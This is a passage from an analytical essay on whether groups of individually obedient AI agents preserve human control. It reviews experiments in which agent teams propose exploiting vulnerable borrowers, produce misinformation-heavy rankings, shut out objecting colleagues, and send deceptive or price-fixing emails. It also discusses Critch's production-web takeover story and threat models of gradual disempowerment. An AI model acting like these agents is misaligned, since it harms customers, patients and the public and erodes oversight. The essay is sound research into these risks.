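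A bolder version of the argument doesn't rely on cooperation. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so each will tell their AI to oppose any arrangement that would take it away, and if enough of them succeed, humans will stay in charge. This version depends on human groups keeping their share of influence, because it assumes that an AI working for one person can protect that person's position while everyone else's AI does the same for its own user. Even if it can, some people might keep their power while nobody can change the direction of the world as a whole.

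## Experiments on groups of individually well-behaved AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents that behave well individually also behave well in groups. Each agent is a language model with a role, some tools and a way to send messages. Researchers usually give the same task to one agent and to a team of its copies, then compare what they produce.

In April 2026, Shen and colleagues did this with 12 tasks, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten of the tasks placed the agents in a consultancy that had to write a proposal for a client. Each of these ten was modelled on conduct for which a US federal agency had pursued a real company or person. In one, a bank wanted 25 per cent more profit from consumer loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities who extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused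 to help exploit these customers and suggested a fairer plan, but a team of agents proposed finding such customers by zip code and advised the bank to keep records that would defend the practice to regulators.

Other language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business and for ethics. The business criteria came from consulting competitions, and the ethics criteria were adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. The single agent's refusal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics, while the team's loan plan scored 5.5 and 2.5. Across the ten scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Excluding refusals, which get close to full marks for ethics, reduces the gap to 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' work less ethical, by a somewhat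 smaller margin than the AI graders did.

The ethics grade measures how well a proposal fits the developer's norms, not how well it follows the client's instructions. The team gave the bank more of what it had asked for than the single agent did. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the team was better at direct alignment and worse at social alignment. The consultancy results therefore show groups becoming less scrupulous, but not less obedient to the client.

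The two software tasks include clearer failures of obedience. In one, the agents had to write a program that recommends 50 news articles, attracts as many views as possible and keeps misinformation below 5 per cent. False articles drew more views in the test data, so the program could not do both. In one pair of runs, misinformation made up 20 per cent of the single agent's list and 88 per cent of the team's. One team member had written a document promising to minimize misinformation, but another had written code that ranked articles higher if they looked false.

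### Why the teams did worse

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that splitting up a task tended to remove the ethical limits on it. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering what the whole proposal was for. Agents that did object had little effect, because the others stopped emailing them and passed the work to agents that would continue it. Some agents also failed to object when they had reason to. One approved a colleague's plan that would maximize misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

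The gap varies between models. It nearly disappeared in the consultancy with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, but stayed as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's models, partly because single agents running on GPT-4.1 also scored badly on ethics.

More capable models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that 28 of them have. The program had to catch 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had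 to choose which goal to miss. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. In the news task, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. An operator could not have predicted either result by testing one agent alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news task. Each coder did its own part and left the rest alone, which is usually what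 people want from an obedient AI.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The team did best when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's files. This remedy is simple, which is encouraging for people who think the aggregation gap can be closed. But it worked because the team already had a manager who could hand out that authority, and competing hospitals or countries have no such manager.

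### Groups that settle on what their members lean against

A group can also go wrong without any division of labour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) took 50 copies of a model and assigned each copy one of two opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and were shown no arguments. The researchers measured these responses for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

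"Aligned" here means only that an agent follows its model's own leaning, which is the side a group moves towards when it starts out evenly divided. Some of the pairs of options are harmless, such as cats and dogs, so a "misaligned" group has not necessarily gone against what any human wants.

De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula described the agents' choices well for almost all models and opinions:

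P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion, and m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). The model's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a mild leaning towards the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion about 60 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group hold the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the agent picks the first only 6 per cent of the time. A group that starts this way will favour the second opinion for a long time, with more than 95 per cent of its members supporting it even though each leans towards the first.

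Groups can get stuck like this on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with a small version of Gemini, and about 30 per cent with a small version of ChatGPT. They do not get stuck when the model's leaning is strong. For example, Gemma groups always returned to favouring renewable energy, however many agents started out favouring fossil fuels. Groups can also have tipping points, where a temporary push from outside moves them to a new position and they stay there after it ends. These were small models, but within each of three model families the larger version tended to follow the majority more.

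The formula shows how a group can fail the test of collective control. With β at 2, a large majority for the second opinion persists as long as the leaning towards the first stays below about 0.27. Every member could therefore change from leaning slightly against the first opinion to leaning slightly towards it, and most of the group would still hold the second. The result applies less directly to agents that represent people, because an AI that votes on its principal's behalf should report what the principal wants, whatever the other AIs say.

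Großmann cites two more experiments with similar implications. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private conversations could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, although they did not always act on what they had discussed. Bajaj and colleagues substantially altered a group's decisions by changing the order in which the agents interacted.

### Reliable groups of unreliable agents

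Human institutions rarely depend on every member being trustworthy. Companies have auditors, and journals send papers to reviewers. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a group of AI agents that writes documents. One agent drafts the text. Another compares it with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. A third, which cannot open the sources, judges whether the argument is clear and complete. The software enforces these limits on access, so an agent cannot ignore them.

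Waites ran 474 projects, of which 69 per cent were completed. The checking agent rejected 52 per cent of the 733 documents it examined. In the 98 projects with a full set of quality scores, the score rose by about 25 points out of 100 from the first draft to the last. In one project, the drafting agent was asked for a literature review but given only a raw list of search results. It invented themes for the review in its first draft. By the fourth, after rejections and a low score, it refused to make anything up and offered four alternatives.

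This is the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found, but the evidence is weaker. Waites did not give the same projects to a single agent for comparison, all the agents ran on Claude models, and people supervised the work throughout. The quality scores came from the system's own critic. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of genuine quality control, but accepting half the documents at random would produce the same split. Waites acknowledges that the results are a reason to run controlled experiments and not definitive evidence.

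It is also unclear which part of the design helped. Reviewers in the coding teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied could also hold work back, but this did not reliably make the teams safer. Perhaps checking a claim against a source is easier than deciding how much to spend on catching another case of sepsis. Even so, a group can plausibly be better or worse than its members, depending on how people organize it.

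### Many owners, few models

The agents in these experiments worked on one shared task or represented nobody. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined a situation closer to a world of separate owners. In its simulation, agents, usually four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year, and each agent was scored only on its own profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited dishonesty. Of 2,583 emails between the agents, 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion, and such emails appeared in all 20 runs. One agent suggested to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

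About two thirds of the offending emails contained false statements of fact, and many of these may have been honest mistakes. The researchers could check the agents' recorded reasoning in 218 cases, and it confirmed a bad intention in only 33. Price-fixing is more relevant to the aggregation gap, because an agent that fixes prices may serve its owner well at customers' expense.

AIs with separate owners may also be less independent than their owners think. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*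 (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random and independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but any mistake the models share would shut a person out of the whole market, even though every employer controlled its own AI. Employers may have no reason to avoid this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring system can look best to each of its users and still make society worse off, because its failures coincide.

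*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on the models compared and the amount of agreement expected from independent models. Good models should agree on many things. Shared errors are a problem mainly when people rely on one AI to catch another's mistakes, as Waites did with agents from a single model family.

In finance, many firms already use the same AI suppliers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 per cent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent used Google's and 35 per cent used Anthropic's, with many using more than one. Among regulators, 48 per cent used OpenAI's models, so a supervisor's AI could overlook the same problem as the bank's. These figures count users, not decisions, so they do not show how much of the financial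 system would make the same mistake at once.

### From group behaviour to human control

Großmann uses several of these experiments to argue that alignment does not compose, but they rely on different notions of alignment, and his caveat about whether the agents were fully aligned beforehand matters. In the consultancy they evidently were not, since single agents that accepted the client's request averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics. An agent that stops writing to colleagues who raise objections arguably has its own flaw, which cannot appear while it works alone. Developers who test only single agents will miss the flaw in either case. But the aggregation gap concerns AIs without such flaws, and the experiments provide only suggestive evidence about those.

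These experiments also measure what groups of agents produce, not whether people could have changed it. The owner of a consultancy team that failed could still switch it off, rewrite its instructions or appoint an ethics lead, so no one lost control. Some experiments give agents competing interests, including the vending-machine simulation and games in which language models share a limited resource. But no human owners directed the vending businesses, so the simulation could not show whether people directing such agents could together change the result. A more direct test would give each of several hundred people an AI to direct in a shared economy, let them change what they wanted from the economy halfway through, and see whether it changed accordingly. Researchers could then repeat the test with a vote, a tax or a common regulator to find out how much control came from the AIs and how much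 from the institution.

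## Delegation to AI as a commons problem

Firms that hand their decisions to obedient AI could end up like the drivers in Braess's example, all worse off because each made the best choice available. The standard model of such situations comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin, whose *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the money from selling it, a gain that Hardin puts at nearly +1. The cow also leaves less grass for the other animals, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. So he keeps adding cows, and the others do the same until they have ruined the pasture.

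The pasture is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to fence off and each user leaves less for the others. The lost grass is an externality because the owner of the extra cow does not pay the others for it.

Hardin's figures alone do not produce a tragedy. If a cow brings its owner a gain of 1 and does damage of 1 shared among all the herdsmen, the group breaks even however many cows it keeps. Ruin follows only if each added cow does more damage as the pasture fills. Hardin grants that a commons may work well for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep people and animals few. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he restricts the claim to an "unmanaged commons", and many communities do manage theirs.

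### What firms could use up

With AI, the shared resource could be the ability of people in a sector to understand, correct and reverse decisions. A bank that automates its lending may need someone who can tell that the system is misjudging farmers, and that person probably learned the trade by assessing loans, perhaps at a different bank. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) argues that the deep expertise within a profession is a commons for this reason. A firm that replaces its trainees with AI keeps all of the savings, while every firm that hires from the same pool bears the later shortage of experienced staff. If the firm keeps paying to train people instead, its rivals can hire them away.

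Lovett expects this to happen only where AI takes over the work that beginners learn from and formal education is a poor substitute for that work. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because novices there learn through physical practice. The argument also depends on AI continuing to need human checks. If AI became reliable without them, firms would lose little by having no experts. People could still lose control, since nobody would be able to judge when a decision should be reversed.

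The evidence for depletion is incomplete, as Lovett acknowledges. Studies that tested people without AI after they had used it found that doing well with AI and doing well alone are different abilities. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, participants performed better with AI but kept no advantage when they later worked without it. Nobody has yet observed the depletion of a whole profession. Firms in the sectors most exposed to AI have begun to cut entry-level jobs, which could be the start of such depletion or a temporary adjustment. It would be hard to tell which for some years, because existing experts would keep working competently while fewer people trained to replace them.

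The loss could begin even before AI can do the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the original version of their position paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. That makes AI more necessary when it arrives.

### A game with 100 firms

Suppose a sector has 100 firms, and each can irreversibly delegate its decisions to an AI, for example by dismissing the people who used to make them. Delegating gives a firm a benefit of 3. It also lowers every firm's payoff, including its own, by 0.05, because it shrinks the pool of people who can understand and correct such decisions.

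A firm that delegates is better off by 3 − 0.05 = 2.95, whatever the other 99 firms do. So all 100 delegate, and each ends up with 3 − (100 × 0.05) = −2. If none had delegated, each would have had 0. Every AI obeyed its firm, and if a firm had asked its AI for advice, the AI would have been right to recommend delegating.

| Damage per delegation to every firm | Nobody delegates | Everyone delegates | One firm holds out while 99 delegate |
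|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −2 | −4.95 for the firm that holds out |
| 0.02 | 0 | +1 | −1.98 for the firm that holds out |

The damage is easy to miss at first because, until 60 firms have delegated, those that have are still better off than when they started. Yet each delegation gains one firm 3 while causing losses that total 5 across the sector.

Talking would not solve the problem either, because a firm that promised to hold back would still gain 2.95 by breaking its promise. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this point about a similar game, in which firms save money by automating but erode the consumer demand they all depend on. The firms would need an enforceable agreement. Whether AI agents could negotiate one for them is a separate question.

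Now suppose that each delegation reduces every firm's payoff by only 0.02. Each firm still gains by delegating, so all 100 do it, and each ends up with 3 − 2 = +1. There is no tragedy, and a regulator who prevented delegation would make every firm worse off. The firms would break even if the reduction were 0.03. Whether delegation to AI is a tragedy of the commons therefore depends on the size of the damage, which nobody has measured. The damage probably isn't constant. A sector with thousands of experts may function almost as well after losing the first few hundred, but could be helpless without the last few hundred.

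The game also leaves out everyone except the firms. Customers might gain so much from cheaper or safer services that delegation would be worthwhile even at 0.05. But firms can also gain while people lose control. At 0.02 all 100 firms have still delegated irreversibly, and if their owners, customers or governments later want people to make the decisions again, that will be just as hard as at 0.05.

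### Offices that relied on effort

Damage to a shared resource is easier to see in public offices. Many of them have relied on the effort of filing to limit how many comments, appeals and requests they receive. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that people could overwhelm such offices even without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

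Once AI removes the effort of filing, each person has a reason to file more to get noticed, and everyone waits longer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that better alignment would not prevent this, because the filings can overwhelm an office without being deceptive or breaking any rule.

Something like this has begun to happen. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources said AI had caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to over 4,000 pages. In 87 per cent of the cases collected, people had used AI to write the text and had usually done the rest of the filing themselves,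 so agents that handle the whole process could make such surges much larger.

Scientific publishing has the same problem. According to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026), researchers submitted 40,363 papers to the online repository arXiv in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

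Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, and some surges began before ChatGPT was released. The extra filings are also not all harmful. Some presumably come from people who were always entitled to a benefit but were put off by the forms. The strain so far has been moderate, and governments have responded in 56 per cent of the cases. They introduced AI tools to help process the filings in 21 cases and made filing harder in 14. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a consultation from certain internet addresses.

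Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most flooding. The measures also resemble what Hardin recommended, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His example was the parking meter, which lets people park for as long as they like but makes it increasingly expensive. But fees and complicated procedures mostly deter people who are poor or bad with computers, so an office that uses them to prevent flooding can end up hearing less from the weakest people.

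These cases support the idea that obedient AI can damage an institution through which people influence the state, but they also show that the institution can often defend itself. An office can do this because it can count its queue and has the authority to set a fee. The professions that Lovett considers most vulnerable largely lack both monitoring and sanctions, so a shortage of people able to correct AI could get much worse before anyone acted.

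### Critch's production web

In March 2021, Andrew Critch published a story about a disaster that no single agent directs. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, rival technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. The software works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and firms that don't do the same fall behind. The most automated firms trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without any outside company. They replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people goods at very low prices.

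Regulators struggle to work out what the firms are doing, and it is hard to bring a legal case against companies that make consumers better off. By the time people agree that the web of firms is working against their survival, they depend on it too much to shut it down. It then uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they need.

Critch retells the story twice, once with engineering automated before management and once with banks that automate themselves to keep pace, and it ends the same way both times. He calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off will catch up and it does not matter who is in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the economy moving toward the same outcome, so aligning or closing one company may not change that outcome. Critch would also try to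 reduce the pressure itself.

Hardin's herdsmen ruin their shared pasture because each calculates that he will profit from adding another cow. The firms Critch describes would not need to make such a calculation, because competition would eliminate those that refused to automate. A conscientious owner could therefore do even less to change the outcome than a conscientious herdsman.

The story is an illustration, not evidence that such a web would form. It also fits poorly with the assumption that every AI obeys, because Critch writes that the firms' real objectives are opaque products of their training and that their directors can no longer tell whether the firms are serving humanity. The story would fit better if each board had ordered its AI to stop consulting it, because consultation is slow, while wishing that other boards would do the opposite. That would explain how the directors lost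 touch. It is harder to explain why AIs that still wanted what their owners wanted would use up the owners' drinking water without warning them. In Critch's third version, which partly answers this, people do appeal to their governments, but countries with strict rules have already fallen behind those with looser ones, and a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. The ending therefore depends on the warning coming too late, which competition makes possible but does not guarantee.

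### Whether the damage would be large and lasting

Firms that delegate badly will suffer for it themselves. A hospital that dismisses its last experienced surgeons may face lawsuits when the machine fails, and its competitors will learn from the mistake. Such losses should slow delegation, but in the game they only reduce the gain of 3, and each firm still has no reason to count the damage it does to the other 99. The losses may also shrink over time. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that giving people an incentive to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

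Another objection is that people can relearn what they have forgotten, so delegation may be reversible. Lambiotte (2026) examined this in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, using a mathematical model in which each person works either alone or with AI. The value of work done alone equals the person's skill, which lies between 0 and 1, while work done with AI has the same value, b, for everyone. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. People occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

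A population of experts takes up AI only if b, the value of relying on AI, is greater than 1, the value of an expert's work. Once everyone relies on AI, b has to fall well below 1 before they go back, because the first people to return have lost their skill and others have little reason to copy them while they relearn. In one of Lambiotte's cases, skill takes five times as long to adapt as people take between decisions, and they return only if b falls below 0.32. Suppose that cheap AI raises b to 1.1 for long enough that everyone adopts it, and that higher prices then reduce b to 0.6. The population would stay with AI even though expert work would be worth more. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold only to 0.49.

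*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also allows for the possibility that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things, which would discourage adoption. It finds that a population can get stuck with widespread adoption only when the loss of skill outweighs this effect. More varied AI output would weaken the effect and make widespread adoption harder to reverse.

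People in Lambiotte's model copy one another and never plan ahead. Someone with a capable AI adviser would know that a few bad years of practice would pay off, and could stop delegating even if others did not. The objection is therefore stronger for individuals than the model implies. It is weaker for a profession, because experienced people are needed to teach the next generation and they may all have retired.

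The philosopher Petr Jedlička raises the broadest objection. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technical progress and a passive public. In his view, these scenarios contain only feedback loops that make things worse, and leave out the ways people interpret a technology, organize against it and change its course. For example, the English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects different paths in the United States, China and the European Union. Fear of powerful AI could cause what he calls a social singularity, an upheaval that comes before such AI exists.

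The 100-firm game has the weakness Jedlička describes, because it contains no workers, voters or governments. If strikes, boycotts or fines reduced a delegating firm's payoff by more than 2.95, no firm would delegate. But his examples are better evidence that people resist new technology than that resistance works. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. People whose livelihoods depend on AI may also organize to defend it.

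Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They doubt this would be enough, partly because unions lose leverage once employers have an alternative to human labour. If they are right, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while firms still need the people who are resisting.

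## Whether keeping each group's share of influence is enough

In the game with 100 firms, everyone can end up worse off even though each firm keeps its hundredth of the sector. Some alignment researchers have argued that keeping one's share of influence would secure most of what people could want from the long-term future. If they are right, obedient AI could provide much of what collective control would by letting every group keep up with the rest.

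### An argument from symmetry

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* analyses games in which players compete for non-negative shares that add up to 1. The games are also symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares.

Suppose that one of 100 players is an unaligned AI, and the other 99 are groups of people whose own AIs are just as capable. If each group chooses its actions by the same method as the unaligned AI, with the same probabilities if it acts at random, then by symmetry all 100 players expect the same share. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects a hundredth, and the people together expect 99 per cent. Taylor proves more generally that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total in any environment, provided it knows how the other side chooses its actions.

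The 99 groups don't need an agreement with one another, because each only has to copy the AI. This makes the theorem attractive to anyone who hopes that individual control will be enough.

A majority cannot always count on its full share, though. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and whoever picked the less popular colour splits a prize. Two of the players are allies, and one picks red while the other picks blue. If the other three all pick the same colour, they win nothing. If they split, one of them shares the prize with one of the allies. So the three get at most half the prize, although they are three fifths of the players, because a group of three contains only one complete copy of a group of two. The problem disappears when the majority is 99 times as large as the minority.

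Copying a strategy is also harder outside a game. The best way to gain resources depends on what one starts with, so the owner of a port can't repeat what the owner of a mine did. People would have to copy the way the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor says it is not obvious how they would do that.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied Taylor's argument to the real world. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains as much flexible influence. "Stealing" means copying. Flexible influence is resources or power that people can decide how to use later. Money in a bank is much more flexible than a half-built cathedral. Flexibility matters to Christiano because people do not yet know what they want in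 the long run.

He thinks the long-term outcome depends mostly on which outcomes are possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. People today can do little to change what is possible, which depends mainly on distant stars, and settling space a few decades sooner makes little difference over such long periods. Unless their decisions cause extinction, they matter mostly because they shift influence from some preferences to others. Much of that influence comes from resources, and an aligned AI can gather resources exactly as an unaligned one would, but for the people it serves.

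Part of this reasoning assumes what is in question here. Christiano expects groups with different aims to reach Pareto efficient outcomes, where nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Otherwise, he reasons, everyone would prefer some change. He adds that this isn't obvious, because bargaining can fail. If the outcome is efficient, the only thing left to settle is who gets what. But the drivers in Braess's example and the 100 firms are stuck with results that all of them would like to change.

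*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an economic version of the same idea. Once AI does all the work and everyone has an equally good AI to manage their investments, everyone earns the same rate of return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed. That would protect a pensioner with modest savings, but someone with no savings would still have none. People also have influence because others need their work, and they cannot invest that influence.

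Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the essay with Christiano, objected that an AI that defers to its user also defers to her mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI free to plan for itself. She may also be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for her to understand. Christiano replied that she could give a much broader instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence that she can use to get what she wants. This might well keep her competitive, but she would direct less of what her AI does, because if she tells it to do whatever it takes to keep up, her competitors largely determine its actions.

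Christiano himself concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it could fail. He wanted to set a modest target for alignment research, building AI that lets people keep up, rather than give a full account of how humanity could steer its future.

### What can fail when every AI obeys

Christiano lists eleven possible failures. He notes that one, about civilizations inside computer simulations, does not obviously break the assumption. The other ten have three main sources.

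| Source of the failure | Christiano's examples | What remains if every AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Some goals are easier to pursue or spread than others | AI that people cannot align, institutions with their own agendas, changes in values between generations, one-sided persuasion, easier coordination around simple goals | Everything except the unaligned AI |
| People want more than influence over the future | Protecting their lives, protecting their minds from manipulation, spending on the present | All of it, if some people care less about these things than others |
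| The total at stake is not fixed | Threats, reckless gambles | Both |

Christiano considers unaligned AI by far the most important failure. If AI is aligned, the competitor is a group of people whose AI faithfully serves aims that others don't share.

Institutions could drift away from everyone's aims if some values make them more effective. A society might end up pursuing whatever it can measure in the short term because large organizations work better that way. Christiano worries about this less than about AI because he thinks institutions are weak. A company with 10,000 employees may be cleverer than any one of them, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. That reason would be weaker if the company no longer needed employees. He says he would worry more about institutions if aligning AI were not a problem, which is the situation assumed here.

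Persuasion can favour some values over others too. It may be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. Obedient AI will help anybody argue for anything, but people with subtle values can't adopt an equally simple message without giving up what they believe.

Simple goals also make it easier to work together. Groups that can write down exactly what they want can agree on an explicit compromise and pool their resources, while others disagree about how to run a joint venture. Christiano thinks people could respond adequately by dividing the proceeds fairly, holding a lottery for control, or letting members vote to overrule certain uses of the money. These remedies are plausible, but somebody would have to set up the institutions for them, and others would have to trust those institutions.

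A small group can sometimes gain from a threat that would not work for a large one. Suppose 99 per cent of the world wants one thing and 1 per cent wants another, and the 1 per cent threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, because it has far more to lose. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

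Groups that don't mind a small chance of destroying the world have a similar advantage, because they can adopt profitable technologies that others consider too dangerous. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. But he says this is only a fact about current technology and that he could be wrong about it.

The effect of spending on the present is easier to quantify. Suppose a group with 1 per cent of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while everyone else spends a tenth of theirs on it and the rest on living well. The group spends 1 and the others spend 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, so the group has 1/10.9, or about 9 per cent, of the influence.

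Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which is correct if people set aside a tenth of their wealth once and never touch it again. If they draw on their wealth every year, the gap keeps growing. Suppose all wealth earns 5 per cent a year, and the group reinvests everything while the others spend enough that their wealth grows at only 3 per cent. The group would then go from 1 per cent of the world's wealth to half of it in about 240 years.

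According to Ramsey's conjecture, as summarized in *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), if people differ in patience, the most patient eventually own all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. The paper's own model avoids this result by changing how people value the future and letting them respond to each other's choices. But if AI did all the work, less patient people might have no wages to live on. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel expect full automation to leave the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of almost everything.

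Patience may also favour people with good aims. Forethought's essay points out that altruists have a reason to save more, since they can help more people later, but also that a patient person may be selfish or devoted to a misguided ideology. Christiano suggests that a majority could tax away the savers' advantage. The majority would need a way to agree on the tax and collect it.

### A game in which surrender pays

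Wei Dai designed a short game to show that copying can fail even when both sides have the same moves. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. Their payoffs are as follows.

| Result | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A would rather win but does not much mind if B does. B cares only about winning. At the first step, A can press a button that ends the game, with a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the prize, or pass. If A passes, B has the same three options at the second step, with the odds in B's favour. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning at the third step.

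We can solve the game by working backwards. At the second step, B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so B will press, and A can foresee this. At the first step, A expects 1.8 from pressing but 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, because B will then press and win 60 per cent of the time. Surrendering guarantees A 2. A therefore does best by surrendering at the first step, which gives B the prize before B has acted.

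A could have pressed the button, as B would have, but that isn't in A's interest because A has more to lose if both sides lose. If A had been as indifferent to B's success as B was to A's, A would have pressed the button and won 60 per cent of the time. Being easier to satisfy puts a player in a weaker position.

Taylor's theorem does not apply here because the game is not unit-sum. Its payoffs add up to 3, 5 or 0, depending on the result. In a unit-sum game, one player's loss is always another's gain, so the more careful player has no shared disaster to fear. This game is also not symmetric, since A values B's victory but B does not value A's. The result is still Pareto efficient and has the highest total payoff, and nobody presses the dangerous button. The only problem is that all the influence goes to the less accommodating side.

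Defenders of the assumption can reply that the long-run future is close to unit-sum, since there is a fixed amount of matter and energy to share. But this depends on how much of that matter and energy the competitors would destroy in a war or use up racing to claim the rest.

### Whether good values can compete

A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is that competition can leave everyone worse off than they need to be, as in an arms race. All the competitors then have a reason to join an agreement, if they can find one that holds. The second is that competition can favour bad values over good ones. An agreement may not solve this problem, because some competitors like things as they are.

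Carlsmith's example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel slightly faster to the next. Anyone who wanted to build something there would consider this a terrible waste. Even an AI obsessed with paper clips would agree to a slower race, since it needs the galaxy to make them, but the locust would refuse because it wants to burn resources.

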